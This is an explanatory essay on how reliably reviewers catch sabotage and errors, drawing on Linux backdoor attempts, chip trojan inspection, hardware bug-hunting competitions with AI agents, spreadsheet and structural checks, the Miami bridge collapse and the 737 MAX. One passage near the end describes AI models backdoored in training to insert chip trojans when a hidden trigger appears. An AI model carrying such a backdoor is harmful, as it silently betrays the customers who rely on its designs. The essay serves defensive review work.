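Linux is the operating-system core, or *kernel*, that runs on most of the world's servers. In 2003 its developers kept the master copy in a system called BitKeeper, and proposed changes had to go through an approval process. Because some people disliked BitKeeper, there was a second copy in another system. On 5 November, Larry McVoy noticed a change in the second copy that had no link to a record of approval. *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, by Pickens, summarises the investigation, which found that nobody had approved the change.

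The change was two lines long, and eWeek's *Security Web Digest* (2003) reported that its author had disguised it as a harmless error check. According to a reader's comment on CITP's *Linux Backdoor Attempt Thwarted*, the tool that produced the second copy flagged the problem, and developers recognised the change as a *backdoor*, a hidden way into a system, only when they discussed it afterwards. The change never reached the master copy. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) says it was clearly deliberate, but nobody knows who was responsible.

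Because the attacker bypassed the reviewers, we don't know whether they would have approved those two lines in the middle of a long, useful change. The case does show that people can recognise sabotage once something else has directed them to its exact location.

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux developers would accept harmful changes from strangers. Using false names, they submitted a handful of small corrections, some of which would have introduced new vulnerabilities. The experiment became public because the researchers wrote a paper about it. In April 2021, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew the paper. Many developers objected that the researchers had experimented on volunteers without their consent.

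None of the harmful changes reached the kernel. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later reported that developers had either caught or ignored all of them. The ignored changes don't count as detected, and there were too few changes overall to estimate a detection rate. Developers also rechecked hundreds of earlier contributions from the university, most of which were good, and found some that needed fixing. This took many people's time, but it is the right response when a contributor turns out to have been dishonest, because there may be more flaws than the one already found.

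Many versions of Linux include xz, a set of tools for compressing data. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz in 2021, did useful work for about two years and became one of its maintainers. Early in 2024, this person released versions with a backdoor that would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected computers over the internet.

On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, made the backdoor in xz public. He found it while measuring the speed of other software, not while reviewing xz. He noticed that remote logins to his test machine used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than they should, and he traced the delay to xz. By then the backdoor was in test versions of several Linux systems, but it had not reached most of the computers that people relied on.

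Nobody independent had to approve Jia Tan's xz releases, so the backdoor wasn't a failure of review in the usual sense. Jia Tan had earned that trust through years of good work. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release might have helped, but xz was a small volunteer project that had been struggling to find even one active maintainer. An organisation that depends on such a project can't assume that someone else has checked it. It can ask how many people must approve each release, and if only one must, it should do some checking itself or wait a while before installing new versions.

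### Making sabotage harder to hide

Since readers miss well-chosen flaws, much of the protection has to come from decisions that someone makes before the review starts.

The most effective defense is probably to have less code that matters. At 125 lines an hour, the pace at which Fagan's teams prepared, one person could read Pvote in less than four hours but would need more than three years to read a voting system of 800,000 lines. Matt Blaze, a security researcher, led a group that had to review a system of that size in less than two months. Even at 400 lines an hour, a single reading would have taken 2,000 hours, and eight people working full time for eight weeks have only about 2,500. A group in that position has to choose what to read, and a saboteur may be able to guess what it will leave out.

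Yee made Pvote small by moving the ballot's appearance out of the program. Officials prepare the screens in advance as a file, and the program only displays them and records the choices. The file also needs checking, but people can do that by looking at the screens. The clinic could similarly separate the few dozen lines that choose and delete records from the rest of its software. If only those lines can reach the records, a flaw elsewhere can do much less harm. The separation needs careful review, and so does everything the small part relies on. Pvote's 460 lines depend on the Python software that runs them and on the operating system, both of which are vastly larger.

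A safer programming language removes some ways to hide flaws. Many of the contest tricks depended on features of C that Java doesn't have, and Craver wrote in his *FAQ* that he chose C because it offers many opportunities for error. Solidity is a language for financial agreements that run automatically on a blockchain, and its developers used the entries from a contest for it to improve the language and its warnings. But people still hid flaws in Hack-a-Vote, which was written in Java, and in Pvote, which was written in Python. Rewriting a large program is also expensive and introduces new honest mistakes, so the choice of language matters most for new code and for the small part that everything else depends on.

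A trusted version to compare against helps reviewers a great deal, as a reference design helps chip inspectors. The students at Rice were not allowed to compare files, and Wagner left the original code out of the public Pvote puzzle because a comparison would have revealed the changes almost immediately. Comparison works well when someone has altered a program that should be unchanged, as in the second Linux copy, but it helps less with a new release, where thousands of legitimate lines may differ.

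If a new program is important enough, two teams that don't trust each other can each write a version and compare the answers. In the arms-control task, each country could write a comparison program, and the inspectors could accept a warhead only if both programs accepted it. A country that wanted to pass off a fake would have to sabotage its opponent's program as well as its own. This approach requires writing a second program, and inspectors would reject some genuine warheads because one program is too strict. Each country would also need assurance that the other's program doesn't leak its secrets.

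Reviewers read the source code that programmers write, but people usually install a compiler's output, which may not match the code that was reviewed. With *reproducible builds*, a project arranges its tools so that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Several independent people can then compile the code and compare their results with the official release. A difference means that something went wrong between the review and the release, whether by accident or on purpose.

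A reproducible build confirms only that a program matches its source, so if the source has a backdoor, the rebuilt program will have it too. With xz, the source package that Linux distributors downloaded differed from the code in the project's public repository, so a careful reader of the repository would not have read everything that went into the program. Distributors who rebuilt the official package would have got matching results and found nothing. To catch the backdoor, they would have had to compare the package with the repository and ask for a reason for each difference.

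## Inspecting chips for unwanted changes

Anyone who rebuilds a program from its source can compare the result with the official release. A company that orders chips can make a similar comparison, but someone has to look inside the silicon. Researchers who compared four finished chips with their design files found 37 of 40 small changes. People who searched a chip design with nothing to compare it with found about half of the deliberately planted flaws. An AI system working on another design did about as well.

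### From design text to silicon

Engineers first describe a chip in a language such as Verilog, stating which values it stores and how those values change at each tick of its clock. Colleagues can review this text much as they would review a program. Engineers then use software to translate it into a network of simple logic operations and to produce a *layout*, a map of where every component goes. Most components are *standard cells*, ready-made groups of transistors that each do one small job, such as checking whether two signals are both on. The cells sit in rows beneath layers of metal wiring, and filler cells with no function fill the gaps between them. The designers send the layout to a factory, which makes the chip.

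| What the inspector has | How to examine it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Design text | Reading it, simulating the chip, using tools that check it against stated rules | The specification, which may be incomplete |
| Layout | Software that works out which circuit the layout contains | The design text |
| Finished chip | Electrical tests, microscope images | The layout |

An inspector who compares a chip with its layout looks for differences between two versions of the same circuit, while someone who reads the design text has to decide whether the circuit is right.

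Mistakes at this point are expensive because nobody can change a circuit after manufacture. Dessouky, Gens and colleagues explain in *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) that a company can sometimes work around a flaw by changing the *firmware*, the low-level software that controls a device, but this often makes the chip much slower. If no workaround exists, the company may have to recall the product.

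### Comparing a chip with its layout

Most companies that design chips send their layouts to other firms' factories, where somebody could insert a hardware trojan. The US Department of Defense first discussed this danger publicly in 2005. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), security researcher Steffen Becker gives the extreme example of an attacker who could shut down parts of the telephone and data networks at the push of a button.

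In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Becker, Kison and colleagues tested whether an inspector could find a trojan, a malicious change to a chip. They used four chips from manufacturing processes known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), where a smaller number means smaller components. Thorben Moos had designed the chips for his doctorate, so the team had both the chips and the layouts. They could not add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the layout files instead, making ten changes per chip at random positions. Other members of the team searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were.

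For four of the changes on each chip, the silicon had a working cell where the altered layout showed filler, as if the factory had added something. For the other six, the silicon had a different kind of cell from the one in the layout. (One of the team's slides gives these two numbers the other way round. The ones here come from their table of results.)

The inspectors milled and etched away the back of each chip until they reached the cells, then took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the layout and cut out an image of every cell. To find added cells, it searched the filler for *vias*, small vertical connections that working cells have and filler cells lack. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the layout.

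| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 36 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 26 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 58 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 40 |

The inspectors found every added cell and missed only three replacements, all on the 28 nm chip. They raised 517 false alarms in total. Ruhr University Bochum reports about 500 among more than 1.5 million cells, while the slides by Puschner and colleagues give a total of 3.4 million cells, probably because that total includes filler cells.

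Image quality explains much of the trouble at 28 nm. On a chip with such small parts, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, and image noise can blur the details that distinguish cell types. Dust and debris accounted for 161 of the false alarms across the four chips. Factors other than size also matter, since the 90 nm chip produced far more false alarms than the 65 nm and 40 nm chips, whose parts are smaller. The researchers expect better results from a clean room, a microscope built for imaging chips, and improved software.

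On the 28 nm chip, a reviewer would have to check 367 flagged cells to find the 7 real changes. One person could probably look at that many pictures in a day. Dismissing a false alarm in software often takes much longer, because the reviewer first has to understand the code.

Ten changes per chip is a small sample. Even finding all 30 changes on the three older chips is compatible with a true detection rate of about 90%. Moos also chose positions at random, whereas a saboteur would prefer the kind of change that inspectors miss. On the 28 nm chip, that would be replacing cells, because the inspectors missed half of the replaced cells. But a trojan that needed five replaced cells would give them five chances to detect it. If they had a 50% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others, they would miss all five only about 3% of the time.

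Some changes would not appear in these pictures at all:

- The team photographed only the layer of cells, so a change confined to the wiring above would not show.
- A factory could alter the electrical properties of the material without visibly changing its shape.
- The method assumes that the original layout is clean. If the designers' own files contain a trojan, the chip will match them perfectly.

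Inspectors also cannot use this method on every chip, because the milling and etching destroy the chips they examine. If the factory put the same trojan in every chip, examining one is enough. If it altered only one chip in a hundred, examining 50 would give inspectors about a 40% chance of including an altered one, and they would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance. The team needed 23 to 53 hours to image each chip, so imaging 300 would take one microscope roughly 9 to 22 months of continuous use.

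Imaging chips takes an advanced laboratory, but Walendy, e7p and Becker point out in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that ordinary computers are enough to analyse the images. The team published its images, design data and software, so others can try to find the three changes it missed.

Designers can also try to make layouts that leave a saboteur no room to insert trojans. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025), four teams totalling 23 chip designers strengthened layouts for a 7 nm process while three experts repeatedly tried to insert trojans. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. This makes inspection after manufacture more important, but Puschner and colleagues did not test it on components this small.

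### Searching a design with no reference

A newly written design has no earlier version to compare it with, so the inspector has only the text, the specification and some idea of what an attacker might want. Since 2018, a series of competitions has given researchers a way to measure how well people inspect designs this way. In the first, Hack@DAC, the organisers planted security flaws in a chip design and gave the teams its full source text. Teams may use any tool and must find the flaws, show how somebody could exploit them and propose repairs, according to the Design Automation Conference, which hosts the event (DAC, 2025).

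Dessouky and colleagues studied the 2018 competition, in which 54 teams took part over 12 weeks. The organisers based many of the planted flaws on ones that chip companies had reported. The teams mostly read the text and simulated the chip. Separately, the researchers tried to find the same flaws with *formal verification* tools, which check whether a design can ever break a rule that an engineer has written down. These are the results for PULPissimo, the design in the final round:

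| Who found the flaws | Planted flaws (21) | Flaws already in the design (10) | All flaws (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition teams | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Researchers with formal tools | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Either | 16 | 10 | 26 |

The planted flaws give the better estimate of the detection rate. Accidental flaws could get onto the list only if somebody had discovered them, so it is no surprise that people found them all. On the planted ones, the teams together found 48%. (The paper contradicts itself about one kind of error that let unprivileged software change protected settings. Its table and one passage credit the teams with finding it, and another passage says no team did.)

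The figure for formal tools is probably too high, because the researchers already knew what each flaw was. Someone who didn't would have had to guess which rules to write. Even with that knowledge, the researchers could write suitable rules for only 17 of the 31 flaws.

Both the teams and the tools missed five planted flaws. One left an encryption key in unprotected memory. The design text did not show where the key would be stored, because the firmware chooses the location when the chip starts. The teams looked only at the hardware, and the tools could not model hardware and firmware together, so having more teams read the same text would probably not have helped.

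Dessouky and colleagues identify other reasons why flaws escape:

- A flaw may involve several parts of the chip. Modelling them all gives the tool too many possible states to check, so engineers leave some parts out, and the flaw may be in one of those.
- A flaw may lie in how long something takes. In another design, the chip took a different number of clock ticks to refuse access to forbidden memory than to memory that did not exist, so an attacker with a timer could learn which addresses were in use.
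- A flaw may involve data left in a *cache*, the fast temporary storage that the tools did not model properly.

Missed flaws can be serious. No team noticed that PULPissimo's internal connections sometimes ignored an error signal. The researchers worked out an attack in which one program makes a stream of invalid memory requests while another makes a single forbidden request. The chip lets the forbidden request through, and the attacker can use it to take control of the whole system. The researchers needed a lot of effort to detect this flaw with a formal tool, even though they knew exactly where it was.

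The competitions also show that a list of planted flaws may not include every flaw in a design. Daniel Holcomb of the University of Massachusetts Amherst said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Hacking SoC IP Under Pressure* that some student teams found bugs that people had accidentally introduced while preparing the designs. Unexpected reports should therefore be checked before they are dismissed as false alarms.

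### What newer tools and AI models find

Recent competitors combine many methods. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe examining flawed versions of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, in competitions in 2024 and 2025. They ran tests on a simulated chip and found that debugging features stayed available in the version meant for customers. Using a formal tool that traces secret data, they found that software could read parts of an encryption key. They also gave the AI model GPT-4o small pieces of the design and descriptions of known weaknesses, and it identified a setting that switched off a defence against attackers who take physical measurements.

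Formal verification, the AI model, and a tool that flags suspicious patterns in the text also all found the same error, that the chip erases a secret at the wrong time. Paria and colleagues confirm each suspicion with a second method before reporting it, which reduces false alarms. They describe representative findings and do not count the errors they missed, so their results give no detection rate.

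Collini, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *MARVEL*, did count. They built a system in which one AI agent (a model that can plan steps and use tools) directs six specialist agents, all running GPT-5. They set it to work on 12 parts of the OpenTitan design from the finals of the 2025 Hack@DATE competition. The parts had about 83,000 lines of text and 39 known flaws. The system made 51 reports:

| Type of report | Number |
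|---|---|
| Real flaw, correctly located | 19 |
| Relevant warning, but no exploitable flaw | 14 |
| False alarm | 18 |

The system detected 49% of the planted flaws. It found all nine flaws in four of the parts, but only one of ten in the part that controls permanent memory. Half of the false alarms came from the three parts that had no planted flaws. The search took about six hours and cost roughly $3 per part, whereas a person reading at 400 lines an hour would need about 200 hours. That makes the system useful for a first check, but a design that it passes could still have many flaws.

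The 49% might also overstate how well GPT-5 would do on a new design. Collini and colleagues argue that the answers were not in the model's training data, because the flawed design and the list of flaws are not public. However, the original OpenTitan design is public, and GPT-5 may have learned parts of it in training, which would have given it a partial reference.

Other tests of AI reviewers gave similarly uneven results. *LASHED*, a 2025 system, combines AI models with automatic checks of the design's text. Its developers judged between 28% and 100% of its reported weaknesses correct, depending on the type of weakness. Other research, such as *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026), looks for trojans after software has translated the text into logic operations, without a trusted chip for comparison.

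Most of the planted flaws in these competitions imitate honest mistakes. A trojan designed to avoid detection should be harder to find, for the same reasons as in software. IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* (2026) came closer to that situation. Some teams used AI models to hide trojans in small circuits, and others used AI models to look for them. Results on small circuits may not carry over to a design with tens of thousands of lines.

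### How often the first chip works

Companies put far more effort into checking their designs than any competition team can, but very few chips work the first time. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, commissions an industry survey from Wilson Research Group every two years. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with the first version they manufactured, down from 14.4% in 2024. Checking the design takes up about half of project time. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presents the survey, as saying that the first-time success rate was historically about 30%.

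The figures need some care, partly because Siemens EDA has a commercial interest in showing that checking is difficult. The survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so older figures are less comparable with newer ones. In 2026, 320 of the 604 participants worked on custom chips, and a particularly large share worked on processors and AI chips, which are hard to design. Foster says the data do not identify a cause. The failures include problems with power, timing and firmware as well as logical mistakes.

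One serious flaw is enough to make a company manufacture a chip again, however many its engineers have already fixed, so a 5% success rate doesn't mean that reviewers miss 95% of flaws. If such flaws occur at random, a 5% rate implies an average of about three remaining per design, compared with about two in 2024 and slightly more than one when 30% succeeded. A team that found 99% of 300 serious flaws would still leave three.

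Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that many of the remaining flaws may be in how a chip's parts interact, since the product can fail under real conditions even when every part passes its own checks. This fits the 2018 results, in which both people and tools missed some flaws that depended on several parts at once.

### Why a reference makes such a difference

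The 93% detection rate for finished chips and the 48% rate for planted design flaws are not directly comparable, because Moos swapped cells at random, the competition flaws were meaningful errors, and the inspectors used different methods. The MARVEL experiment allows a fairer comparison within a single design. Collini and colleagues identified 39 planted flaws by comparing the competition's version of OpenTitan with the public original. Their AI system, working without the original, found fewer than half of them.

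A trusted reference makes inspection easier because the inspector can look for lines that differ from it instead of working out whether each line could cause harm in any situation. For example, an encryption key in the wrong place is hard to recognise as a flaw if the inspector must first understand the whole chip, but a changed line that puts it there is easy to see. The inspector still has to judge whether each difference matters, and relies entirely on the reference being correct.

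Like the clinic's program, an AI-produced design is usually new and has no reference. The specification can partly replace one, and engineers can sometimes prove that a design meets it, but it rarely covers everything the design should not do. The AI model may also be the source of the problem. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) deals with models that an attacker has tampered with during training so that they insert a trojan whenever a request contains a hidden trigger. A chip made from such a design would match its layout exactly, so comparing pictures of the chip with the layout, which revealed 37 of Moos's 40 changes, would not reveal the trojan.

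Customers can reduce how much they have to judge without a reference. They can ask an AI model to modify a trusted design in small steps, then compare each new version with the last. They can also keep the approved design text and check every later stage against it, including the layout and the chip. People still need to read the first version of the text closely, which would take weeks for a design like OpenTitan.

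## Checking the design of structures, aircraft and calculations

A new bridge design, like a new chip design, has no trusted original to compare it with. Instead, a second engineer can separately calculate how the structure will behave under a load and compare the result with the first engineer's. In principle this is a stronger check than reading the design. But people who checked small spreadsheets alone missed more than a third of the errors, and the reviewers of a bridge that fell on a Florida road in 2018 never analysed the joint that broke.

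### What a design check consists of

Suppose the clinic rents the floor above and needs a new steel beam under it, 8 metres long and resting on a wall at each end. The engineer allows for a load of 10 kilonewtons on each metre of beam, roughly the weight of one tonne. Such a beam bends hardest in the middle. Engineers call the bending effect there the bending moment:

load per metre × length² ÷ 8 = 10 × 8² ÷ 8 = 80 kilonewton-metres

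A colleague can check this design in several ways.

| What the checker does | What this can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the author's calculation | Slips in arithmetic, numbers copied wrongly from a table | A wrong formula or load, because the checker uses it too |
| Calculates by another method | A wrong formula, faulty software, a badly built computer model | Wrong inputs that both methods share |
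| Reviews the assumptions and loads | A forgotten load, a use nobody planned for | Slips later in the calculation |
| Carries out an independent peer review, working from the requirements with separate tools | Any of these errors | Whatever the reviewer lacks the time, skill or instructions to examine |

If the engineer had typed 6 metres instead of 8, the formula would have given 45, and anyone who repeated the calculation would have noticed the mistake. If the answer came from a computer model, the checker could add up the load. The beam carries 80 kilonewtons in all, so each wall must hold up 40. If the model shows 25, it has left out some of the load.

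Neither check helps if the clinic plans to fill the new floor with shelves of old paper records. The true load might then be 25 kilonewtons per metre and the bending moment 200 kilonewton-metres. Repeating the calculation, or using better software with the same load, would still give 80, so somebody has to ask how the clinic will use the floor.

Experienced engineers often rely on rough checks like the one with the walls. *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (STRUCTURE magazine, 2006) drew ten of them from interviews with 35 practising structural engineers, for a project on teaching students to judge whether a result is reasonable. Such checks matter more as engineers hand the arithmetic to software. *What is your structural model not telling you?* (Kannan, Hendry and Kaethner, 2016) discusses finding hidden errors in computer models of structures, which always involve approximations and have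 been growing in size. The software can be wrong too. *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models* (Savoie and Frey, 2012) cites an analysis that found eight to twelve serious faults per thousand lines in commercial programs that simulate physical processes. A checker who uses the same program as the author is exposed to the same faults.

Savoie and Frey also tested how easily engineers notice that a model is wrong. They asked 54 engineers to improve a design using a model, without telling them that the model contained a planted mistake. Half of the engineers changed one setting at a time. The other half followed an efficient plan that changes several settings between trials and can cover seven settings in eight trials. Afterwards, 14 of the 27 who changed one setting at a time identified the mistake, compared with 1 of the 27 who followed the efficient plan. Knowledge of the subject helped,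 but less than changing one setting at a time.

This is probably because people can predict the effect of one change and are surprised when the model gives a different result. When four things change together, almost any result looks plausible. These engineers were designing, not checking, so the figures don't measure how often a deliberate check succeeds. But a checker can also change one thing at a time, for example by doubling one load and predicting the result before running the model.

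### People checking spreadsheets

Engineers do many of their calculations in spreadsheets, which also give researchers an easy way to measure how well people check calculations. In the best-known experiment, Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii had students look for errors in a spreadsheet in 1999, first alone and then in groups of three. According to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), individuals found 63% of the errors on average and groups 83%.

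Three people who each find 63% of the errors independently should find 95% between them, by the formula for combining reviewers. The groups found far fewer, so some errors must have been hard for nearly everyone. If a sixth of the errors were invisible to all the students and each student had a 75% chance of noticing any other, individuals would find about 63% and groups about 82%, very close to the actual results. A fourth student would then add almost nothing. The real split between errors was probably less sharp, because most of the groups' gains came from the errors that individuals found hardest.

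The discussion seems to have added nothing. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) notes that Panko's groups gained only by pooling what the members had already found. In the 2008 experiment, students worked alone, and the researchers then combined their results into every possible group of three. These hypothetical groups would have corrected 81% of the errors on average, close to Panko's figure, without any discussion.

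Both rates are probably higher than a real check would achieve. Panko's spreadsheet had only about 20 different formulas, and *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that the students took about 45 minutes to check it. At that pace, a spreadsheet with 1,000 different formulas would take each person more than 37 hours. The students also did worse on longer formulas, which are common in real engineering spreadsheets.

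Later reviews, including *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) and *Thinking is Bad* (2008), repeat the figure of about 80% for groups. *Thinking is Bad* puts individuals at 50% to 60%. These reviews seem to rely heavily on Panko's experiment, so they add little independent support. Results for program code are lower. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites a 1997 study by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals found 23% of seeded errors, groups of three found 44% and the best group found 63%. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) estimates from commercial inspection data that a person inspecting code alone would catch 20% to 40% of errors.

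### Checkers of structures

Researchers have not measured the checking of bridges and buildings nearly as thoroughly. The best-known figures come from Matousek and Schneider, two engineers at ETH Zurich, who studied 800 building failures in the 1970s. They judged that careful reading by the next person to handle the documents would have caught roughly a third of the errors behind these failures, that additional checks would have caught about half, and that the small remainder was unavoidable.

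Those judgements show that checking had room to improve, but they are not detection rates. Matousek and Schneider already knew what had gone wrong, and an error is much easier to see after a failure. Their sample also contained only failures, so it left out errors that checkers found in time and errors that never did any harm.

Melchers and colleagues at Monash University in Australia tried to measure checking directly in *Human Error in Structural Reliability IV Efficiency in Design Checking*, one of a series of reports. They surveyed practising engineers, who checked calculations of the wind load on a low building into which the researchers had put several errors. The researchers compared how often the engineers found each error with its size, its effect on the finished design and the time the engineers spent, and concluded that the existing mathematical models of checking were too simple.

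Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, went on to model three kinds of check separately:

- self-checking, using exam answers that engineering students had gone back over
- an independent detailed check by another engineer
- an overview check, in which an engineer looks over the design as a whole.

*Checking Models in Structural Design* takes some of its data from surveys of practising engineers. Its models allow for the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience, but the paper describes the data as limited and the results as preliminary, so a review leader can't take a dependable percentage from it. It would be more sensible to use the spreadsheet figures, adjust them downwards for a larger job, and expect small errors to get through more often than large ones.

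In *Structural Design and Design Checking* (1989), Stewart and Melchers identified another source of shared mistakes. They pointed to passages that practitioners were prone to misread in design codes, the official rules that engineers must follow. The same wording may well mislead both the designer and the checker.

### A checker who trusts the author

People who assess the safety of nuclear plants have to estimate the chance that a checker misses an error. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a handbook for this by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, as a draft in 1980 and in its final edition in 1983. In the final edition, the estimated chance that a checker misses another person's error on a routine task is 10% with written instructions and 20% without them. It falls to 1% if the checker has to take a measurement instead of just looking.

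Those values are for a checker who works independently. Swain and Guttmann also gave formulas for a second person influenced by the first. N is the chance that a checker working independently would miss an error. The table shows how the chance of a miss rises with the amount of influence, which the handbook calls dependence. The last column uses N = 40%, the miss rate of a typical software review.

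| Dependence on the author | Chance of missing the author's error | If N is 10% | If N is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 10% | 40% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 43% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 23% | 49% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 55% | 70% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

High dependence means that half of the time the checker accepts what the author did, and the other half checks it properly. A reviewer who would find 60% of errors when checking independently then finds 30%.

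The formulas are a convenience rather than a measurement. Swain and Guttmann say that most of the probabilities in the handbook are extrapolations from other work or their own judgement, and they warn of wide margins of error. They write in the preface that the draft has had a detailed review but "we can almost guarantee that some errors remain". They also exclude malicious behaviour, so none of these numbers applies to an author who is hiding something. The NRC has since developed a method for working out how the first person's error changes the situation for the second, and recalculating the second person's chance of failure from that.

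*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a review of checks at a British nuclear operator, found that two-person checks had become a superficial routine in which the checkers were not independent. People assumed that somebody else would spot any error, and they hesitated to question a colleague of higher rank. Sometimes the procedure itself passed information from the first person to the second, who then expected to see it. Watson and Sides note that industries trust these checks despite a lack of evidence that they work, and that in some cases one person does better than two.

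The easiest remedy is to withhold the original answer from the checker. If the clinic's engineer gives a colleague the drawings and the intended use of the floor, but not the figure of 80, the colleague has to work out a number before comparing the two. Two engineers who trained together may still make the same assumption about the load.

### The Florida bridge

On 15 March 2018, a partly built footbridge at Florida International University in Miami collapsed onto a road that was open to traffic, killing six people and injuring ten. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) gives an unusually full account of how a formal review missed a fatal error.

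The span was a concrete framework in which a sloping member at the north end pushed outwards against its joint with the deck. Construction Dive reported that this push was almost double what the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had estimated. FIGG had also overestimated the joint's strength.

A checker who only repeated the arithmetic in FIGG's strength calculation would have confirmed the result, because the problems were in the inputs. Friction helped to hold the joint, and the bridge's weight increased that friction by pressing the two surfaces together. FIGG multiplied the weight by 1.25. Engineers normally use this factor to be cautious about loads, but here a greater weight made the joint look stronger, so the factor reduced the margin of safety. Federal highway engineers said that the factor should be 0.90 and that nobody could reasonably justify more than 1.0. FIGG also assumed that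 the builders would roughen the concrete surface, but they did not.

Florida's transport department required an independent peer review because the design was unusual. The rules required the reviewing firm to verify the design with different software and its own methods, rather than only check the designer's calculations. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review and had not budgeted for an outside firm. After the department objected, FIGG asked for bids. The engineering firm Louis Berger offered a thorough review for $110,000 in ten weeks, and two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

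Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge as one structure and calculated the forces in its members, using different software from the designer's, as the rules required. He did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and schedule did not allow it. The span collapsed during construction when a joint failed. Nobody had changed the scope agreed in the contract, and Louis Berger had certified that it had reviewed the plans and that they met the requirements.

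The firm was also unqualified. Florida had rejected its 2013 application to work on complex concrete bridges because its engineers lacked the required experience. A technical error caused the department's website to list the firm as approved, and Louis Berger sent FIGG a printout of the listing. FIGG did not ask for the official letter, and the department did not check its own records when it received the certificates.

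The NTSB named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause and the inadequate peer review as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the collapse might not have happened if Florida's manual had required a qualified reviewer to check the forces at every joint. The manual called for a comprehensive review but did not mention joints, so a reviewer on a tight budget could leave them out and still sign. ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a commentary by a committee of American civil engineers, stresses the importance of defining roles and responsibilities in complex projects.

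Cracks in the bridge offered a second chance to find the error. On 24 February, workers heard a loud crack and found damage near the joint. The cracks grew much worse after the builders set the span over the road on 10 March, until some were more than 40 times as wide as engineers generally accept. FIGG, which had made the error, judged whether the cracks were dangerous and repeatedly told the others that they were not a safety issue. On the morning of the collapse, the parties met to discuss them. The inspection firm recorded in its minutes that FIGG assured everyone the span was safe, while FIGG recorded that nobody expressed concern. That afternoon, workers tightened steel rods in the damaged member, a change that FIGG had recommended and nobody had independently reviewed, and the bridge fell.

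Anyone who receives a signed review should therefore ask the reviewer for a list of what they did not examine. Louis Berger's engineer knew what he had not examined and told investigators when they asked.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike Louis Berger, which had the complete drawings, many officials never received important facts they needed about the design of the Boeing 737 MAX.

The airliner had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically tilt the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The first version worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of signal, and could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and made it depend on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that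 sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly, as it did on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft but delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, as is common in aviation. The US transport department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not given the FAA certification documents describing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not. In 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Separate groups had each received only some of the information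 about the system, so it was hard for anyone to understand it as a whole.

Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements. Only one of the pilots stood trial, and a jury acquitted him. Whatever the pilots' motives, the officials were reviewing an earlier and much milder version of the system than the one in the aircraft.

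In its safety assessment, Boeing also made the doubtful assumption that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within seconds. It tested this in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the tests did not reproduce the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The crews in the two accidents had to work out what was wrong while dealing with several warnings at once.

MCAS largely did what Boeing had specified, so a reviewer who checked the program perfectly against its specification would have passed it. The errors were in letting one sensor activate the system and in the assumptions about how pilots would react. Review leaders can partly guard against such errors by requiring the author to submit every later change that increases what the design can do, with an updated assessment of the harm it could cause, and by having one person read all the changes and assessments together.

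### A check that came late and worked

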